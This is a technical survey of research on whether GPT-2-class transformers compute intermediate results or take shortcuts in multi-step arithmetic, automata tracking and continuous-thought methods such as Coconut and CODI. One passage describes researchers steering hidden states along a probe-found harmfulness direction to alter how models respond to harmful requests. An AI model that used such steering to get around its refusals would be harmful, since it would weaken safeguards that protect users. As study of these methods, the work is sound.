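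This shortcut suits shuffled problems because the model can read each number's sign from the equation that contains it. It doesn't have to work out the order of the equations, which would explain why forward, reverse and random orders gave such similar results.

The explanation fits long problems better than short ones. A model that only chained numbers would miss nearly all the two-step problems with a subtracted variable, about a quarter of the total, but this model answered every two-step problem correctly. It also solved most three-step problems with one subtracted variable. One possible reason is that the training set contains roughly a quarter of the possible two-step templates (about 97,000, given 23 numbers and two operations) but only about one in 360 of the possible three-step templates.

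The researchers also looked for the shortcut in a model's internal states. The 12-layer model was too inaccurate for this, so they used a 24-layer GPT-2 that started from OpenAI's pretrained weights. In three-step problems with no subtracted variable, changing the first number affected only the states at number tokens and at the output. This suggests that the model combined the numbers directly, without using the states at variable tokens. When an equation subtracted a variable, the state at that variable's token mattered too. The 24-layer model therefore seems to combine the numbers directly when that works and to look up the variable when it doesn't.

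### More data and pretrained weights

Lin, Xie and colleagues repeated the test with other models and larger training sets. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems in random order, by number of subtracted variables. The rows with more templates use the same 24-layer model.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
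| 24 layers, starting from OpenAI's weights | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| With 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| With 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting from pretrained weights | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

The extra layers alone do not explain the improvement, because a 24-layer model trained from scratch did no better than the 12-layer one. Similarly, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that on logic problems, models with 16 or 32 layers did not outperform an 8-layer model unless training included an additional corrective objective.

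Lin, Xie and colleagues conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw, since even the best GPT-2 model failed more than half of the problems in which all four variables are subtracted. But the table fits a more limited conclusion, because a model that only chained the numbers would fall to near-chance accuracy with just one subtracted variable, and four of these five models stay above 80% with two. Those four must have learned something that handles subtracted variables in most cases.

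The remaining failures may occur partly because these problems are rare. Only one five-step template in 256 subtracts a variable at all four opportunities, so a training set with 25,000 such templates contains about 100 of them, and one with 500,000 contains about 2,000. The ordered model trained on the same mix without developing this weakness, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Training on equal numbers of each type would show how much rarity contributes.

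### Shortcuts that are always right

Skipping the intermediate results doesn't have to produce wrong answers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study automata, simple machines that are always in one of a finite number of states. Each input $\sigma_t$ changes the state according to a fixed rule:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

A transformer that simulated the machine one step at a time would need a layer for every input. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that is correct for every input sequence of length $T$ but uses a number of layers that grows more slowly than $T$.

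A light switch is the simplest example. Suppose each of 100 inputs either flips the switch or leaves it alone. A model can count the flips and check whether the total is odd, instead of following the switch from one input to the next. One transformer layer can do this, with attention producing the count and the MLP checking whether it is odd.

Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this exact kind exists for every automaton. A model can combine neighbouring inputs into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 inputs. A fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length if the automaton belongs to a large class they call solvable, whose members can be broken down into counters and simple memories. For the other automata, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, no fixed number of layers is enough at every length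 unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The arithmetic in Lin, Xie and colleagues' study belongs to the solvable class, at least when the equations are in order. Each step after the first turns the previous result $x$ into $s x + c$, where $s$ is −1 if the equation subtracts the variable and +1 otherwise. If $c_1$ is the result of the first step, the final answer after $k$ steps is

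$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \prod_{j>i} s_j \pmod{23}.$$

In words, a model can add up the numbers as before, but it must reverse the sign of each number once for every subtracted variable that comes after it. For "a=6+2, b=3−a, c=4+b", this gives

$$-(6 + 2) + 3 + 4 = -1 \equiv 22 \pmod{23},$$

which is correct, although the calculation never produces the value of b. The shortcut that Lin, Xie and colleagues describe therefore fails because it leaves out the sign changes, not because it skips the intermediate results.

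The exact method is much harder when the equations are shuffled, because the sign of a number depends on which equations come later in the calculation, and the model can determine that only by tracing the variables. The simpler chain needs no tracing and gives the right answer to about a third of the five-step problems in the training data.

### What models learn on longer sequences

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models from scratch, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 inputs. With enough layers, the models reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences for every automaton, including two outside the solvable class. These results come from the best of 20 training runs, and training was often unstable. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorisation can't explain their accuracy.

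However, the solutions were fragile. In the light-switch task, accuracy fell when flips were more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model counts the flips but learns whether a total is odd or even only for totals it saw in training. If so, the shortcut would be exact if fully learned, but is unreliable because the model has learned only part of it. LSTMs, an older kind of network that updates its state one input at a time, stayed accurate in both tests. So did transformers that wrote out the intermediate states and favoured recent tokens.

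Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked more closely at what such models learn. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained and some from scratch, to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Probes and activation patching gave no evidence that the models followed the objects one rearrangement at a time. Instead, the results matched a method that combines neighbouring rearrangements into ever larger groups:

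$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).$$

Some models first computed whether the number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used grouping to choose among the rest. GPT-2 models split about evenly between this method and grouping alone, whether or not they started from pretrained weights. Even the order of the training data could determine which method a model learned. Models that used grouping alone generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

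These findings don't contradict the step-by-step calculation in Lin, Xie and colleagues' ordered model. Seven steps fit into 12 layers, but 100 rearrangements wouldn't fit into GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at one per layer. A model may calculate step by step when it has enough layers and combine steps when it doesn't, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

Long sequences are still difficult for some current models. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models had to track room swaps in documents with 1,000 events. By reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, and five solved at most one.

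### Is a fixed layout a shortcut?

Lin, Xie and colleagues apply the claim in their title to both of their models, but their evidence supports it for only one. They argue that even the model trained on ordered equations avoids real reasoning because it never has to track variables. The variable in each equation is always the result of the previous one, so the model can ignore the variable's name. Shuffling the equations at test time would presumably break this method.

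The model trained on ordered equations depends on a fixed layout, which is a limitation because real problems often present information out of order. But it still computes each intermediate value, stores it and uses it in the next step, and it can do this for more steps than its training problems had. It therefore isn't taking a shortcut in the sense of bypassing intermediate results. For the 12-layer model trained on shuffled equations, the title's description of shortcuts fits well on problems of five or six steps and less well on shorter ones.

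The shuffled model's failure also leaves open the possibility that a network of this kind can learn to track variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model with GPT-2's general design and rotary embeddings on 450,000 short programs. The model has 37.8 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", followed by a request for the value of one variable. Finding the value takes up to four steps, and irrelevant assignments separate the relevant ones, so the variable needed at each step isn't always defined on the line before.

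The model learned in three phases:

1. It learned to answer with a number instead of a letter, which gave about 12% accuracy.
2. It learned to pick the number in the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56%, because long chains often start there.
3. Much later in training, it learned to follow the chain of variables, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues patched the model by changing the starting number. In most programs, the number's influence moved from variable to variable through the layers, as expected if the model follows the chain. But when the answer to a multi-step program was in the first line, the model copied the number to the output position almost immediately. It had kept the early guess and learned to override it where it was wrong. A model with nearly perfect accuracy can still skip the intermediate steps on some inputs.

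This task is easier than shuffled arithmetic because a program always defines a variable before using it, and the model only has to copy a number, not calculate with it. The result suggests that GPT-2 struggles to combine variable tracking with arithmetic, or to handle equations that refer to variables not yet defined. *Assign and Add* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these causes. It trains a small transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?" and holds out some pairs of numbers and some variable positions separately, so each skill can be tested on its own.

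The late third phase also suggests that Lin, Xie and colleagues may have stopped training too early. When they included every possible order of the equations in the training data, the loss on test problems soon began to rise, which they interpreted as overfitting. But in the grokking experiments, models generalised only long after they had fitted their training examples, so much longer training on shuffled equations might have produced a different result.

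A model's method can be sound even if people calculate differently. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learn to add long numbers starting with the leading digit, although people start with the units because carrying runs from right to left. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on problems whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next. One attention head learned to copy the answer to "x times y" when the question was "y times x". This avoids a calculation and is correct whenever the order doesn't matter. Treating "3−a" like "a−3" applies the same shortcut to subtraction, where the order does matter.

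### The same test on large models

Lin, Xie and colleagues also tested four large models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They asked for direct answers to three-step problems and excluded responses with written steps. They kept all results between 0 and 22, so the models did not need to know arithmetic modulo 23.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variable to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not calculate every step in sequence, because if it had, nine steps should have been harder than three. The result is easier to explain if GPT-4o chained the numbers instead.

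The researchers repeated the test with word problems about people who own apples. With the sentences in forward order, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% with no subtracted variable, 47% with one and 28% with two. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 98%, 79% and 35%. Lin, Xie and colleagues report that the order of the equations affected accuracy much less than subtracted variables did. Claude is a partial exception, because its accuracy on word problems with two subtracted variables fell from 35% to 5% when the order was reversed. A model that only chained the numbers would have been about equally accurate in both orders.

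Subtraction itself could account for part of the decline. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that several language models were 30 to 50 percentage points less accurate at subtraction than at addition. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored almost 100% on addition and about 57% on subtraction. A problem with two subtracted variables always contains at least two subtractions, while a problem with no subtracted variables may contain none. Comparing "3−a" with "a−3" in otherwise identical problems would keep the number of subtractions the same.

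The 2024 results are weak evidence about current models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 newer models on three tasks without written steps, including arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Many of the models did better on some tasks when a fixed sequence of irrelevant tokens, such as a list of animal names, came before the answer. Qwen3.5-397B, however, scored close to 0% on the arithmetic whichever sequence it received. The arithmetic problems don't vary the number of subtracted variables, so they can't show whether a model calculates the intermediate results or chains the numbers. No one appears to have published a repeat of the subtracted-variable test on models from 2025 or 2026.

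## GPT-2 models that feed hidden states back as thoughts

Continuous thoughts let GPT-2 small run through its 12 layers several times before it answers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, a widely studied way to train a model to do this. Hao and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2.

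### How Coconut works

A marker after the question switches the model to latent mode. The model takes the vector at the marker's position, after the last layer and the final normalisation, and uses it as the input at the next position. The output there becomes the input at the position after that, and so on for a fixed number of thoughts. A second marker then switches the model back to text. If the markers are at positions $i$ and $j$, the input at position $t$ is

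$$\text{input}_t = \begin{cases} h_{t-1} & \text{if } i < t < j \\ e(x_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the final hidden state at the previous position and $e(x_t)$ is the embedding of an ordinary token. With six thoughts, the model makes seven passes, so a calculation can run through up to 84 layers of GPT-2 small in sequence.

Training introduces the thoughts in stages. Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution for her total time has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

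1. The model first learns to write all three steps and the answer.
2. Two thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer.
3. Four thoughts replace the first two steps, and then six thoughts replace all three.
4. In a last stage, the model still has six thoughts, but the researchers remove any steps that remain in longer solutions.

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the model isn't trained to reproduce "10 × 3 = 30" in its first two thoughts. Those thoughts can contain anything that helps it predict the text that follows.

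### How much the curriculum achieves alone

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on three datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems like the one about Carmen. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic problems about invented categories. In one ProsQA problem, Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus and every terpus is a gerpus. The model must use these statements and a dozen others to decide whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus.

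The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. One version kept the curriculum but removed the written steps without putting thoughts in their place. Another replaced the thoughts with pause tokens, which are learned fillers that give the model extra positions to compute in but don't carry the last layer's output back to the first.

| GPT-2 trained with | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
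|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Thoughts but no curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Curriculum with no thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scores 20 percentage points higher than the model trained only on answers, but the curriculum of gradually removing written steps accounts for 19 of those points on its own. Coconut's high score is therefore mostly evidence that this curriculum is a good way to train GPT-2, and little evidence about the effect of continuous thoughts.

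On GSM8K, by contrast, Coconut scores 10 points higher than a model trained on the same curriculum with pause tokens, which is good evidence that feeding the hidden state back helps with arithmetic. How much it helps is uncertain because that depends on the quality of the curriculum. iCoT, an earlier method that removes the written steps one token at a time and uses no thoughts, reaches 30.0%.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found that a model trained with Coconut's curriculum forgets what it learned in earlier stages. They mixed examples from those stages into the later ones and report that GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 41.1%, although one of the paper's tables still gives 34.1% for the improved version.

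### CODI and self-distillation

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's lower accuracy to its curriculum and instead trains the model in a single stage. It uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own hidden states on an easier version of the task. The same GPT-2 is trained on two tasks. As the teacher, it learns to write the solution steps and the answer, with the correct steps in its input during training. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers.

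Both versions write "The answer is:" before the answer. At the colon, the teacher has access to the written steps and the student only to its thoughts, so CODI trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\big|h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\big|,$$

where $M$ is the number of layers. This loss changes only the student's states, and CODI adds it to the ordinary prediction losses for both tasks. The student also passes each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back.

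The researchers leave the last step out of the teacher's solution. If the solution ended with "30 + 40 = 70", the teacher could copy the 70, and its hidden state at the colon before the answer would contain little information about the earlier steps. Including the last step lowered the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%.

GPT-2 small scores 43.7% with CODI and 44.1% with written steps, and CODI takes about a third of the time per problem. On three other arithmetic datasets, CODI does slightly better than written steps. With Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model about ten times as large, CODI scores 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps.

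Without the loss that links student and teacher, GPT-2's accuracy falls to 24.5%, only about 5 points above a GPT-2 trained on answers alone. The model still feeds back six thoughts and learns to write correct solutions in its other task, but like Coconut without its curriculum, it hasn't learned to use the extra passes well.

### The claim that thoughts search several paths at once

A written step has to name one category, so if Eva is both a sterpus and a zumpus, the model has to choose which to follow and may pick a dead end. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can represent several options at once. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method that explores all paths one step at a time.

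In an ideal version of this search, the thought after $t$ steps would be a superposition, a sum of the vectors for every category reached so far:

$$h_t \propto \sum_{c \in S_t} v_c,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of those categories. In Eva's case, the set would begin with sterpus and zumpus, and the next thought would add jompus and timpus. After two more thoughts it would contain gerpus, and boompus would still be missing.

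According to Cui and colleagues, *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph problem to prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can reason effectively with thoughts that each encode several searches at once. A second paper explains how training could produce such thoughts. Both results concern simplified models, so they don't establish what GPT-2 learns on ProsQA.

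Hao and colleagues looked for this behaviour by ending latent mode early, so that GPT-2 had to write the remaining steps, and measuring how likely it was to name each category next. In one problem, "lempus" led with 33% after one thought. After two thoughts, "rorpus" led with 87%, although it follows from a different first category, "grimpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

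This shows that the model had not committed to the candidate it first ranked highest, but it is weak evidence of a search. Any language model spreads its probability over several candidates when the next word is uncertain, whether or not it has explored what follows from each. Accuracy also rose as thoughts replaced more of the written steps, but this could equally be because the model had fewer chances to write a false step.

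Dilgren and Wiegreffe provide stronger evidence against the claim in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). They trained GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and CODI, using six thoughts, and then inserted the end-of-thought marker early to force an answer. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps before their answers stopped changing. If the latent models do search, they can evidently do it while reading the question.

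Unlike the answer-only models, the models trained with thoughts had also been trained on correct solution steps. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe adapted a method from Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues and trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with thoughts. On the two logic datasets, Coconut's thoughts gave no advantage over answering directly, and CODI's thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' ablation. On GSM8K, the models were still more accurate with written steps than with thoughts.

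Cui and colleagues tested the search claim on GSM8K, where GPT-2 does depend on its thoughts. They gave their improved Coconut model between one and five thoughts, sampled the rest of the solution 100 times, and counted the different next steps. They compared it with a model that wrote all its steps, which they started with the same number of fixed written steps.

| Steps already taken | Different next steps, thoughts | Different next steps, written | At least one correct answer, thoughts | At least one correct answer, written |
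|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 79% | 55% |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 76% | 48% |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 70% | 46% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69% | 44% |

The thoughts left many more possibilities open than written steps did, but the number of next steps peaked after two thoughts and then fell. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model discards options instead of searching them all. The larger variety also didn't help the model choose the right answer. The most common of its 100 answers was correct 39% of the time after five thoughts, compared with 44% after five written steps.

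The argument against breadth-first search is less convincing than it appears from the numbers. A word problem usually has one correct result per step, so a model that solves it well should have fewer options left near the end, even if it considered several at the start. Many of the varied answers may also be errors. The experiment shows that a continuous thought narrows the next step less than a written step does, but it doesn't show that the model follows the alternatives in parallel.

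### Corrupting the thoughts

Adding noise to the thoughts also tests whether a model depends on them. Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent state just before the model answered. In GPT-2, the noise was over 100 times as large as a typical thought.

Two of the tested methods control the content of the thoughts more closely. SIM-CoT, applied here on top of CODI, trains a decoder to reconstruct the matching written step from each thought. CoLaR trains each thought to match the average of the vectors for several written tokens, in this case five. The table shows accuracy before and after the noise was added.

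| Method | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34% → 4% | 98% → 89% | 37% → 21% | 99% → 99% |
| CODI | 44% → 9% | 81% → 81% | 56% → 27% | 100% → 100% |
| SIM-CoT | 42% → 7% | 81% → 76% | 56% → 10% | 100% → 98% |
| CoLaR | 18% → 3% | 78% → 47% | 25% → 3% | 98% → 61% |
| Written steps | 44% → 0% | 81% → 0% | 62% → 0% | 91% → 0% |

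On ProsQA, three of the four latent methods lose little accuracy when noise is added to their thoughts or the thoughts are removed entirely. On GSM8K, noise eliminates most of GPT-2's accuracy, but Llama keeps about half of its accuracy under Coconut and CODI. Llama depends more on its thoughts when each step is supervised, as in SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT and CODI are equally accurate without noise, but noise reduces SIM-CoT's accuracy to 10% and CODI's only to 27%. SIM-CoT makes little difference on ProsQA, however. CoLaR is the only method that clearly depends on its thoughts there, but it is much less accurate on arithmetic.

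The comparison with written steps is misleading. ProsQA questions have two possible answers, so a model that could no longer reason but could still respond would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the noise stopped the model from giving a usable answer. That could happen whether or not the written steps contained the reasoning.

Cui and colleagues call it a shortcut when a model answers correctly without its thoughts. Such a model bypasses the thoughts, but it may still work out the intermediate results within the ordinary forward pass. Llama 3.2 1B scores 31% on GSM8K when trained only on answers, and about 30% when trained with CODI but given no thoughts. The CODI-trained model may be answering directly, about as well as it would have without CODI.

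Some ProsQA problems can be solved without following the chain. In Eva's problem, the only way to be a boompus is to be Tom or a storpus, and only Tom is a storpus. A model can rule out "boompus" by working backwards from it, without following any path from Eva to "gerpus". The noise tests can't distinguish this shortcut from real chaining in the forward pass.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a milder intervention in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B with Coconut and CODI. They then replaced one of the six thoughts with zeros, let the model compute the rest and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed their answer in 10% to 20% of problems or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The effect depended on which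 thought they removed, and in several cases removing one near the middle had the largest effect.

A single missing thought may have little effect because later positions can still attend to the others, so these rates probably understate how much the model depends on its thoughts as a group. However, they also include changes from one wrong answer to another, which provide no evidence about correct reasoning.

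Li, Bai and colleagues also traced how changing one thought affected the model's predictions at later ones. In GSM8K solutions with written steps, each step mainly influenced the next one. Continuous thoughts often influenced much later thoughts directly, and in Coconut the first ones often affected the last. This pattern could still come from step-by-step calculation. For example, Carmen's sudoku time doesn't depend on her crossword time, so the result of the first multiplication is needed only for the final addition.

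### Larger models that ignore their thoughts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the harshest assessment of Coconut in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluding that its thoughts are placeholders rather than reasoning. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, not GPT-2, and first trained them on ProntoQA.

In one experiment, researchers tried to change how a model responds to harmful requests. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions, then shifted the model's hidden states along the direction the probes found. They applied the shift either at the five continuous thoughts or at the tokens of a written chain of thought. GPT-4o judged whether the response changed as intended.

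| Model | Success when shifting written steps | Success when shifting thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 10% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 12% | 0% |

In another experiment, they gave Llama 3 8B the thoughts it had produced for a different question. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed at 61%. When they swapped written steps instead, accuracy fell from 63% to 43%.

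These results show that the models barely used their thoughts on these tasks, but the tasks hardly required them. A model can refuse a request or recall a fact without a long calculation, and the researchers had trained the thoughts on ProntoQA, where GPT-2 doesn't need them either. A written chain also has many more tokens than the five thoughts, which gives the intervention more places to act. Swapping the thoughts still changed 18% of the MMLU answers.

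Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut encourages models to learn shortcuts from flawed training data. They altered MMLU so that C was the correct answer in about 75% of the training questions, which meant a model could guess from the answer's position and ignore the question. On a balanced test, about 70% of the trained model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training.

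They then took training questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions, and added long passages about the correct answers. The model learned to answer with whatever the passage described. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the passage described the correct answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage described a wrong answer.

Any model could learn these patterns, with or without thoughts, because they predict the training answers so well. The researchers argue that the thoughts make the problem worse. They cite the share of HotpotQA errors that followed the misleading passage, which was 20% after a first round of training on written steps alone and nearly 100% after a second round that introduced thoughts. But by then the model had also seen the flawed data twice. Comparing it with a model trained for as long on written steps alone would show how much of the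 rise was due to the thoughts.

### Reading the steps of a calculation

GPT-2 needs its thoughts for arithmetic, and researchers can often read the calculation in them. Shen and colleagues projected CODI's thoughts onto GPT-2's vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and compared the top five tokens with the intermediate results in the reference solution. When the model answered correctly, they found the right intermediate results in 97% of problems with one such result, 84% of problems with two and 75% of problems with three. Thoughts with a readable result tended to alternate with thoughts that seemed meaningless.

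CODI's thoughts contain more than the readable intermediate results. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only these results before its answer, it scored 34.0% on GSM8K. Adding the operators raised the score to 35.7%, still well below CODI's 43.7%.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a program to search for entire solutions. It worked backwards from the answer and checked whether each number in a correct solution appeared among the top ten tokens earlier than the result it helped to produce. For Carmen's problem, the top token in the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut was 30 at one thought, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end.

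In correctly answered problems, it found a complete solution for this model 65% of the time, or 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. CODI on either base model, and Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question but only 8% to 17% without them, because their thoughts mostly contain results and not the numbers that go into them. A control search for solutions to five other problems of the same length found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time, so allowing ten tokens per thought does not by itself explain the matches.

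A second method doesn't require the correct solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each thought and looks for a calculation that could produce it. For example, if the number is 30 and a possible calculation is 10 × 3, the method changes the 3 in the question to 4 and checks whether the thought now shows 40. The researchers tried three such changes for every step, on 460 problems that each contained only distinct, single-token numbers.

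When GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, the researchers could confirm every step of the solution in 93% of problems if only one of the three changes had to work, and in 67% if all three did. When it answered incorrectly, the share was much lower, by up to 62 percentage points. The thoughts therefore change with the numbers in the question, as they should in a real calculation. Because the test changes the question and not the thought, it doesn't show that the model uses the 30 readable in its thought to reach 70. But together with the loss of accuracy under noise, these results make step-by-step calculation the best explanation for many of GPT-2's correct answers on GSM8K.

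### Longer chains of multiplication

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a simpler task that let them trace each intermediate result. The model receives a list of numbers and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 modulo 50. The model is GPT-2-style and was trained with CODI and six thoughts. It has only three layers, so it is much smaller than a GPT-2-class model.

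On problems with two hops, as in this example, the logit lens could decode the intermediate result at all six thoughts. Liang and Pan then used activation patching to test which states the answer depended on. They changed the second number in the input, which made the model fail, then restored one state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state at the opening marker after the second layer corrected every answer. Restoring the first thought corrected about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring later thoughts corrected none, even though the intermediate result was just as readable there. The model had therefore done much of the first hop before it produced any thoughts.

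By contrast, attention carried the last number directly to the position before the answer, where the model combined it with the intermediate result. The model still did a two-step calculation, but only part of it took place in the thoughts.

Both intermediate results were readable with three hops, but usually only the last one or two were readable with four or more. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts on these longer problems didn't make it form the whole chain. The table shows accuracy for different moduli, averaged over all problem lengths up to 32 numbers.

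| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 43 (prime) | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 48 = 2⁴ × 3 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 49 = 7² | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 = 2 × 5² | 100% | 44% | 26% |

Liang and Pan attribute the pattern to how much of the earlier calculation still affects the answer. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results. For example, 3 × 10 and 8 × 10 both give 30, so the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on whether the earlier result was 3 or 8. In general, multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges $\gcd(x, m)$ earlier results into one. With a prime modulus, no allowed multiplier merges any results, so the answer still depends on every number in the list.

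Their results suggest a gradual difference rather than the split they describe between prime and composite moduli. CODI does badly on 49 and 46, though neither is prime. Only 6 of the 48 possible multipliers share a factor with 49, and most of those that share a factor with 46 merge results only in pairs. CODI does best on 48, where about two thirds of the multipliers merge results, often in large groups. The low score for written steps at modulus 43 also suggests that some of these tasks are simply hard to train on.

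CODI therefore succeeds on long problems mainly when the model can safely skip early intermediate results. This shortcut is often valid because those results no longer affect the answer. When every step matters, written steps are far more reliable.

### Why the studies disagree

The task explains most of the disagreement. Studies that found inert thoughts mostly used logic problems, general knowledge or requests that need no calculation, while those that found readable steps used arithmetic. GPT-2 can learn to solve ProsQA within its 12 layers once the curriculum has trained it on the solution steps, so it gains almost nothing from learning to use its thoughts. On GSM8K, the same curriculum without thoughts reaches only 22%, so thoughts have much more room to help.

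Llama 3.2 1B loses less accuracy than GPT-2 small when noise destroys its thoughts, because it can answer more word problems directly. Its thoughts are also harder to read under Coconut, where the share of problems with a confirmed solution was up to 49 percentage points lower than for GPT-2. Under CODI, the two models' shares differed by no more than 8 points.

Training determines what the thoughts contain. Coconut replaces written steps with thoughts, CODI trains the thoughts to lead to the same result as a model that has read those steps, and SIM-CoT requires each thought to encode one step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the readable solutions may result from this training on written steps. A model that learned to use continuous thoughts during pretraining, without written solutions, might calculate in a form that projecting the thoughts onto the vocabulary can't reveal.

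## What probes, lenses and patches can show in a small model

If GPT-2 small answers the coral reef prompt correctly, a researcher could make three claims about the Great Barrier Reef's role in the computation. The model's activations may encode the reef's identity. Later layers may use that information to predict "Australia". The model may also normally reach the answer this way, when nobody intervenes in the run.

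A probe or a lens can show only that the intermediate entity's identity is present in the model's activations. To show that the model uses it, the researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes to match. Even a matching change doesn't establish how the model normally reaches the answer. The model may usually answer from the association between "coral reef" and "Australia", and use the name of a reef only when an edit makes its representation unusually strong.

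### Combining the reading with the answer

The table shows what a researcher may conclude from a lens or probe reading together with the model's answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge entity readable** | The first hop probably took place, if the reading beats a control. Only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on it. | The first hop probably took place, and the failure lies later. The model may not know the second fact, may reach it too late or may hold the bridge entity in an unusable form. |
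| **Bridge entity not readable** | The model may have used a shortcut, or it may hold the bridge entity in a form that the tool misses. | The cause is open. The model may not know the first fact, may not have made the hop or may have made it in a form that the tool misses. |

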